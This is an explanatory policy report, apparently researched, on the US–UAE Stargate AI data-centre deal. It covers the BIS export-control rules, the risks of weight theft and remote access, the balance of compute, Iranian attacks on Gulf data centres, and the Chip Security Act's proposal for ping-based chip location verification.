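# The US–UAE AI chip deal and the debate over controlling AI computing power abroad

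## What did the United States and the UAE agree, and what are the terms now?

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for technology cooperation. Its main project is a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), which the partners intend to fill with American chips. It would be the largest such site outside the United States. The deal intensified a dispute in Washington over who may hold large amounts of AI computing power and how the United States can keep control of it abroad.

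The dispute is about chips because they are the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Developers need very large numbers of specialised processors to train a leading AI model and then run it for users. These chips and the data centres around them are usually called compute. Algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be emailed across a border, but chips travel as freight in heavy server racks. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the deal, wrote that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. The best chips are also scarce, and a handful of US firms, above all Nvidia, design them. Because those firms are subject to US law, Washington can decide which foreign buyers they may serve.

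That decision belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS mainly uses export licences, which permit particular shipments and can carry security conditions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to add a worldwide scheme to this case-by-case system. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect and just before the campus announcement. Older rules still required US approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration had dropped the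 idea of a successor to the Diffusion Rule, according to a law firm's client note, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

### The framework, published and reported

The official text, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only a few paragraphs long. In it, the United States agreed to support a 1 GW data centre, the first part of the 5 GW cluster, on condition that it meets "robust US security standards". The two governments also agreed to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days.

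According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release of 15 May, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus on a 10-square-mile site and US companies help to operate it. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The two governments reserved the compute for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft). They also promised stricter know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud provider establishes who a client is before renting out capacity.

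The 1 GW first phase is called Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). In exchange, Emirati money goes into American sites. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes these as "dual investments", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) later refers to an Emirati commitment to match them.

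Most public information about the security terms comes from the Emirati side. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled US technology must follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, undergo regular audits and third-party validation, and accept active oversight by both governments. The ambassador did not say who the auditors are or what happens after a failed audit. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised to authorise only data centres operated by US-approved companies. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let US policymakers check that nobody was using its clusters improperly (The National, *UAE receives first shipment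 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026).

In May 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to US companies building in the country. Neither government has published this quota, the best-known number in the deal. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That term is unpublished too. Both terms may well be real, but outsiders cannot read their wording or hold either side to it.

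### How large the campus is, and how much of it exists

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation think tank, estimated when the deal came out that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which has to cover the server, networking and cooling as well as the chip itself. The figure for the newer GB300 systems is almost the same. The analyst firm TrendForce put a server with 72 of these chips at about 140 kW, or 1.9 kW per chip, according to Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

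| | Chips | Power at 2 kW per chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full campus | 2.5 million | 5 GW | Heim's estimate |
| Reported yearly quota | 500,000 | 1 GW | Press reports only |
| G42's reported fifth | 100,000 | 200 MW | Press reports only |
| G42's licence of November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 70 MW | US approval |

The reported quota fits the published plan fairly well. One year's chips would fill the 1 GW first phase, and five years' chips would fill the campus. G42's share for a single year matches the 200 megawatts (MW) that the partners promised to switch on first. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* also gave 100,000 chips as the likely figure for that stage. These matches make the leaked numbers more credible but do not confirm them.

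Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an older standard chip) with the same total performance. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects about 253,000 H100-equivalents at 200 MW and about 2 million at 1 GW. Computing power grows eightfold while electrical power grows fivefold, because later chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the total bought worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The 1 GW first phase would equal a tenth of that, and the full campus about half, if its ratio of computing power to electrical power were the same. The campus's eventual share will be smaller, because the world's stock will be much larger by the time the campus is finished. At full capacity, the campus could use as much as a quarter of the electricity the UAE consumes today, according to Zanon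 (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

The United States actually licensed far less. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 and as many for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At 2 kW each, G42's chips would need 70 MW, while Just Security estimates a 100 MW data centre. By either figure, the licence covered at most half of the campus's first 200 MW. G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the campus was "going to require a lot more", in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). BIS had issued other licences under the framework, worth billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia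 UAE sales*, so the 35,000 figure covers only G42, not the whole country.

On 8 May 2026, Al Otaiba announced that a "first batch" of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, without saying how many. Just Security found that G42 had received only a first batch before July 2026.

As of early December 2026, no chips have been publicly confirmed to be running at Stargate UAE. In late October G42 still expected the first 200 MW within the year but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Epoch AI's page, last updated on 23 November, lists current capacity as zero, with 200 MW projected for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028. The zero may be out of date, because the latest satellite image behind it is from November 2025. The other 4 GW are still only planned. Since Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres,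 officials have been considering several sites instead of one, although G42 maintains that work is progressing as planned.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced much of this shipment-by-shipment licensing with a list of trusted recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

BIS sorts countries into groups, which determine how much exporters can send there without a licence. Until July the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover destinations of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology. BIS removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, which is made up mostly of close US allies. Companies can normally ship many military and dual-use goods to A:5 countries without individual licences, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. For the UAE, BIS limited that exception to recipients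 it has approved by name.

Moving the UAE out of group D:4 would, by itself, have ended the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips there. Since abandoning the Diffusion Rule, BIS has enforced that requirement only in certain D groups, including D:4, and against companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS therefore continues to enforce it specifically for the most powerful chips sent to the UAE or transferred within it, and has named the UAE in the regulation so that a less powerful class of controlled chips also needs a licence. Exporters are exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are approved entities, which BIS lists in a new supplement to its regulations.

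That list includes UAE government agencies, among them the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. It also includes eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on it are G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, which are approved for chips but not for the wider Strategic Trade Authorization.

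BIS made a weaker commitment to MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI. It wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. As Morgan Lewis points out, the regulation itself contains no such statement, so MGX's shipments still need licences.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to notify the applicant. Officials weigh each request against US security and foreign policy interests, looking at the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. The rule does not cap the number of approved entities or the number of chips each may buy. Separate prohibitions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to everyone, including approved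 companies.

Chip exports to the UAE are now licence-free only for the government and approved companies, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. A private Emirati bank or a state-owned oil company still needs a licence, and G42 would need one to transfer its own chips to either. Many accounts have wrongly described the change as applying to the whole country. Just Security, for instance, wrote that the Commerce Department had "lifted restrictions on the export of advanced AI computer chips" to the UAE. That description is partly true, because the approved entities include the companies building and operating the Abu Dhabi campus. These companies no longer need individual licences, to which BIS could attach security conditions, and critics regard the loss of those conditions as a serious loss of control.

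### Whether G42 becomes an American company

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote in the preamble that the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply for approval through the 30-day process.

BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean very different things. A company can incorporate in Delaware while its shares, managers and data centres all stay in Abu Dhabi. Majority American ownership would be a much bigger change. Emirati officials have reportedly promised this, and Just Security quotes an undertaking that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". In September 2026 G42 was in preliminary talks about bringing in a US company as majority shareholder and was also considering a new entity in the United States, according to press reports relayed by the Chinese financial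 site Eastmoney in *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). It had made no final decision. The American private equity firm Silver Lake already holds a stake.

If the date passes with no restructuring and no new approval, G42 will again need a licence for each purchase, and BIS will again be able to set conditions. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate Stargate UAE, would keep their own approvals, but that may not be enough for new hardware to keep reaching the site. A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only when the final recipient and all end users are on the list, and Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips there.

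## Does frontier-scale compute in the UAE make AI less safe or the world less stable?

If the approved companies build the whole Abu Dhabi campus, it will hold frontier-scale compute, meaning enough computing power in one place to train the most capable models of the day or deploy them widely. Most analysts who have studied such plans accept some American AI infrastructure in the Gulf, but they disagree about how much, under whose control and on what conditions.

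### The case for building in Abu Dhabi

Electricity is the main attraction of building AI data centres in the Gulf. In late 2024 Transformer, an AI news site, reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while total US generation would grow by only about 30 GW. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, thought the United States could build only a few 5 GW data centres by then, even with government help. He said Gulf states build power plants faster because they have experienced builders, ample resources and lighter permitting.

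The Emirati record supports him. The UAE built four nuclear reactors with a combined capacity of 5.3 GW in just under 12 years, while the two newest American reactors took 14 years and supply 2.2 GW. These figures come from *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Four researchers wrote it after visiting the country in late 2024: Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, then at CSIS; Lennart Heim, then at RAND; and Sam Winter-Levy, then at the Carnegie Endowment. The views are their own, not their institutions'. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation, but not for RAND's participants.

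The UAE has limited spare power, so the full campus probably depends on new power stations. The accountancy firm PwC forecast in 2024 that the UAE would have 26.6 GW of generating capacity in 2030 and use 21.2 GW, leaving 5.4 GW. The first gigawatt of the campus fits easily into that surplus, but the full campus would take nearly all of it.

American companies would also be on site, reportedly with four-fifths of the chips. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) preferred American subsidiaries or joint ventures to sole control by a Gulf company, because Washington has more ways to hold an American company responsible. They added that even American companies see little of what their customers do with rented chips.

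The remaining argument concerns China. G42 told the CSIS visitors that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft executives argued that further chip exports would lock the UAE into American technology, because changing cloud systems is expensive. The visitors doubted this, since G42 could afford to switch. But Emirati officials repeatedly told them that America's technological lead was the main reason for siding with the United States.

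Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, thought it implausible that the UAE would turn to China in the near term if Washington refused to supply chips or demanded too much, because China could not make enough advanced chips for itself. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute was more concerned, warning in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* that Chinese AI is cheaper and that for many countries "good enough is good enough". Both can be right, since China may be able to sell a government adequate AI services without being able to supply enough chips for a 5 GW campus. If so, the United States can attach strict conditions to the campus without much risk of losing it to Huawei.

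### Theft of model weights

A data centre that trains or runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so every new site gives thieves another place to steal them from. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that companies building abroad should expect it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights". Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed. One of his reasons was that US intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft overseas.

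The best public evidence on security at Emirati data centres is the CSIS group's tour of a 21-megawatt site that G42 had built for Microsoft. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 controls from a standard US government catalogue. The security the visitors saw was consistent with normal commercial practice, though they could not fully verify it. Commercial practice mostly protects against criminals and breaches of privacy, not against a determined attack by a state such as China. The group cited a RAND analysis that found that protecting model weights requires much stronger security than AI companies or cloud providers then had, in the United States or the UAE.

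Weights stored in the US are therefore exposed to Chinese hackers too. In Abu Dhabi, the host government also has physical and legal power over the site and a record of digital espionage. The CSIS paper cites a *Wired* investigation of years of covert hacking by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a firm it controlled. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. US defence contractors reportedly audit the G42 sites that Microsoft operates, which should make theft by insiders harder. How much a thief could gain at Stargate UAE depends on which models OpenAI runs there.

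### Remote access and the July 2026 rule

Export controls were designed for goods that cross borders, but a customer in Shanghai can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi without anyone moving it. Pilz said Gulf companies could provide "cloud access to China" or train models themselves and send them there.

Suspicion of the UAE is based on its ties to China rather than on documented misuse of American chips. G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser as G42. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of G42's data centre builder in 2021, works with Huawei as well as with Microsoft and Amazon. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. One Emirati strategist told the CSIS group that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to policymakers, although others said they accepted decoupling for AI.

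Few of these analysts want to bar every Chinese customer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop Chinese users from training advanced models remotely and from any military or intelligence use. They would leave ordinary cloud services open, because Chinese customers' dependence on foreign providers gives the United States some influence. A cloud company can enforce these limits only if it knows who its clients are and what they are running. G42 says that it checks customers closely, especially those training frontier models. But one of its executives complained to the CSIS group that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors, which gives the company a commercial reason to relax its checks.

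The legal force of the safeguards therefore matters, and the July 2026 rule set off a dispute over it. The Just Security article argued that the rule removed limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through export licences that approved companies no longer need. It also predicted that model weights would become harder to protect, since the US government would have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

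Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called commentary on the change "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He said the company had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft and would not loosen them, a reply that 蕃新聞's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026) covers in more detail. He described the company's physical and digital security as the "gold standard".

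The text of the rule mostly supports the critics on the law. BIS included no conditions on remote access, model weights, audits or reporting. Controls on dangerous end uses remain in force and reduce the risk somewhat. The rule also requires all end users to be approved entities. This would restrict cloud access if renting a chip made someone its end user, but in the Federal Register BIS relied on an existing definition and did not mention cloud customers. It also did not say whether the conditions on earlier licences still apply to chips already shipped.

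Al Kaissi was describing his company's intentions rather than its obligations. He may be sincere, but outsiders cannot verify what he said because the detailed protocols are unpublished. G42 has also announced a plan to build "cryptographic accountability" into its computing systems, which could eventually provide better evidence than a promise.

Washington still has some leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that AI chips last only three to five years, so G42 will keep needing new ones, and its approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts. But ending a company's approval is drastic. A licence condition lets officials respond to a smaller breach, such as a missed audit, without risking the whole relationship.

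### The balance of compute

Even a perfectly secure campus could weaken the American position if it grew large enough. Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has made the fullest proposal for avoiding this. The proposal is her own, as CNAS takes no institutional positions.

She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, partly because AI companies use their best models and spare compute to develop the next generation, so a lead tends to grow. A large training run may also produce unexpected and dangerous capabilities, which she would entrust only to very close partners. If the United States ran short of electricity, she would turn to Australia and the United Kingdom. She cites as a precedent Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert that the US and Australian governments share.

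Other partners would get "subfrontier" compute, enough to build useful services on American technology but not enough to lead. Egan supports the Gulf partnerships on those terms. She asks for strong physical and digital security, thorough customer checks and measures to stop chips reaching China, with the security requirements of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule as a baseline. Overall, she says the safeguards must keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the US in compute.

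Egan cites an IFP estimate that training a leading model will require 5 GW by as soon as 2030, and a RAND prediction of up to 8 GW. The finished 5 GW campus could host a frontier training run by itself under the IFP estimate, but would fall somewhat short of RAND's figure. The first gigawatt is well below both.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered thresholds in chips, which can be set beside the Emirati numbers at about 2.5 H100s per new Nvidia chip.

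| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| G42's licence of November 2025 | about 88,000 |
| Diffusion Rule limit for a highly secure foreign company, by 2027 | 320,000 |
| Gulf companies on track for frontier-scale data centres | over 400,000 within two years |
| G42's reported share of the quota over two years | about 500,000 |
| Possibly the world's largest training cluster, if one company holds it | over 1 million by 2027 |
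| First gigawatt of Stargate UAE | about 2 million |

G42 is known to have a licence for a modest amount of computing power. Its reported quota would take it past the lower threshold in two years, and the first phase would pass the higher one if G42 counts as the holder of the chips. But these thresholds date from May 2025 and go out of date quickly. Egan cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months. A cluster that would have led the world in 2025 may be ordinary by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt to be complete.

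So the first phase is within Egan's limit on size. The whole campus would not be, unless the United States builds much faster or several companies divide the site. An unnamed US official told reporters that the most powerful training facility of 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The deal has moved further from Egan's position on safeguards since she wrote, because she wanted binding requirements and BIS has dropped the licences that imposed them.

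Defenders of the campus can answer that it is not meant for training. G42 executives told the CSIS group that they hoped to reach about 5 GW in the UAE and use most of it to run models for customers. This is only a partial answer, because newer models use far more compute while they work through a problem, and Egan counts the ability to deploy AI widely as part of the lead she wants to protect.

Chips alone do not make a country an AI power. Emirati technology professionals told the CSIS group that local models performed poorly compared with American ones. According to a report cited by Just Security, only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. The Emirati government could in theory seize the data centres and combine them for one huge training run. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that would be difficult, especially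 if several companies owned the chips, and Washington could respond by cutting off replacement chips.

Influence over rules could shift sooner. Transformer noted that the country hosting compute has more say over safety regulation and who may use the chips. Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin made a similar point in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*. As an example, they said police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI to search footage from thousands of cameras, and they feared that better systems would further restrict dissent.

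After weighing all this in early 2025, before the campus deal, Heim and his co-authors were willing to support Microsoft's projects in the UAE, then only 160 MW, but not to endorse G42's larger ambitions. They also wanted Washington to consider what would happen if a nondemocratic government with strong Chinese ties came to control a world-class model.

### Attacks on the data centres

Shortly before the war with Iran, Yacoubian and Zabin warned that Iran and its allies, who had attacked oil facilities in earlier conflicts, could now target data centres, their power supplies and the undersea cables that connect them.

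Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline at the beginning of March 2026. They were still offline in July, according to Just Security, when a ceasefire collapsed and missiles struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Satellite images suggested that construction there was continuing, though the war was thought to have almost certainly slowed it.

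American data centres in the Gulf did not deter Iran from attacking, although some observers had expected them to protect the region by giving Washington a stronger reason to defend it. They may still draw the United States further into the region's conflicts, as Yacoubian and Zabin predicted, and that is the clearest way the campus could make the world less stable. An attack like Iran's destroys computing capacity without giving anyone a model or a chip. It would do more harm if more of the world's AI services depended on the site.

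War also weakens the economic case. Two of the Just Security authors had modelled data centre costs. In their model, a 100 MW site took about 22 months to connect in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. They then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones.

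The delay alone turns a two-month advantage into a four-month disadvantage. G42's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt, including its energy supply, at $45 billion, so insurance at 0.5% a year would cost $225 million annually. Some American sites are much slower than the average, though. New data centres in Virginia wait between four and seven years for a grid connection, according to Egan, and a company in that queue might still choose Abu Dhabi.

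Adamson, who had by then moved to IFP, raised the attacks at a Carnegie conference in May 2026. She granted that the region's money and energy could make it attractive for AI but saw "a certain level of hesitancy" in Washington's slow approval of chips, as Bhakta (2026) reported in *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*. Soliman replied that unclear American policy was the bigger problem, because long indecision could slow AI development and investment. BIS has since removed much of that uncertainty for the approved companies, but it cannot prevent missile attacks.

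### Accidents and loss of control

Almost all of this literature is about states stealing technology from one another or falling behind. Little of it covers accidents or AI systems that their developers can no longer control. Egan cites autonomous cyberattacks, biological weapons and unexpected capabilities as reasons for American leadership but does not analyse them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy ask which country would have the final say over AI systems in Gulf data centres but leave the question open.

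A model's behaviour depends mainly on how its developer trained and tested it, so there is no obvious reason why it should be more likely to malfunction in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. Location matters more after something goes wrong, when investigators need access to the site and someone needs the authority to shut the system down. The US and Emirati governments might disagree about when to do that, particularly if Emirati public services depended on the same machines. Theft connects location to safety more directly, because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Better protection for model weights would therefore reduce the danger of accidents as well as the danger from rival states.

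## Could location checks on chips, as in the Chip Security Act, keep exports under control?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification, a way to check that an exported AI chip is where its seller or owner says it is. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, a week before the United States and the UAE unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. House members introduced their version on 15 May, the day of the unveiling. The announcement cannot have prompted the Senate bill and probably did not prompt the House version, although the sponsors may have known that talks were under way.

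The deal could still have won support for the bill later, but the bill's advocates have mainly cited smuggling to China. A letter on the annual defence bill published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked Congress to close gaps in export controls that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, wrote of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress complained in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS doesn't know either. The campus makes this problem more serious because it could hold up to 2.5 million chips.

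### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The best-known method is ping-based location verification. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. In a secure design, the signal contains a fresh random number, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key held in its hardware. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from recording an answer in advance.

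Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). A signal has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi in 5 ms, it is at most 750 km away. That rules out China, which is about 2,400 km away at its nearest point, and even a 15 ms reply would do so. Iran is harder to rule out because much of its south lies within 750 km of Abu Dhabi. Excluding it would take a reply in about 1 ms.

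A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far, because busy networks and indirect cables add delay and light travels through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Operators can repeat the ping, keep the fastest reply and use several servers to narrow the area. Even then, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing another outlet, reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found the accuracy to be about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Dubai but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

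Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. A ping is harder to fake because a distant chip's reply cannot travel faster than light. A capable adversary might instead extract the chip's secret key and have a machine in Abu Dhabi answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

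### From the first bill to the defence bill

Cotton's bill identified the high-performance AI chips it covered by their export classification, the code BIS gives each type of controlled product. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

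The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, longer than under the original bill. The chosen mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques already feasible.

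The department could also choose the method. The options include inspections, company statements and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. These differ greatly in strength, since a company that diverts chips can also sign a false statement. Rehman's main objection is that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The department could require surprise audits in its regulations, but it could also satisfy the act with a weak scheme.

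Supporters and opponents have argued over whether the bill would put a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) in every chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper written before the March version, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" one. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a block on use outside a set area). A company could still add one voluntarily.

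Some accounts give the committee's vote on the bill as 42–0, and others describe a voice vote. Neither version includes a recorded vote against it. The 42–2 vote sometimes cited alongside it was on a different bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the committee had passed in January.

Few bills of this kind become law alone, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate leaders put the Chip Security Act into a package of amendments to the NDAA for fiscal 2027, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The package also contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Rocco, writing for an advocacy group, welcomed all three in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen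 AI Chip Export Controls*. By mid-October the full House had passed its own NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

The chip bills gained momentum in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval negotiators needed and that they expected to release the defence package within days.

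As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not law, and its final wording was not public. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That looks low if Scott's approval really was the last one needed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the programme that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants money for defence and the war with Iran.

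### How much smuggling there is to catch

The case for location checks depends on how many chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would equal about a third of China's AI computing power, 3% of the world's, and a third of what Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE to hold.

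Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely number of chips each sells. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different assumptions and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first.

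| | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The detection rate matters most, but it is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The combined range is also narrower than the range from either method alone because averaging smooths out extremes. That is reasonable only if the two methods do not share the same errors.

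Two unproven cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the database. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres.

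Even so, large-scale smuggling is very likely. Estimates from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, though all three rely partly on the same CNAS assumptions. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. If the allegations in the cases are true, people have diverted tens of thousands of recent Nvidia chips in full-sized servers, which weakens David Sacks's argument that AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle.

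A single inspection is not much of a safeguard either. One $120 million order on Epoch AI's list was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching the diversion, and pings are easy to repeat.

### Whether the checks would work, and at what cost

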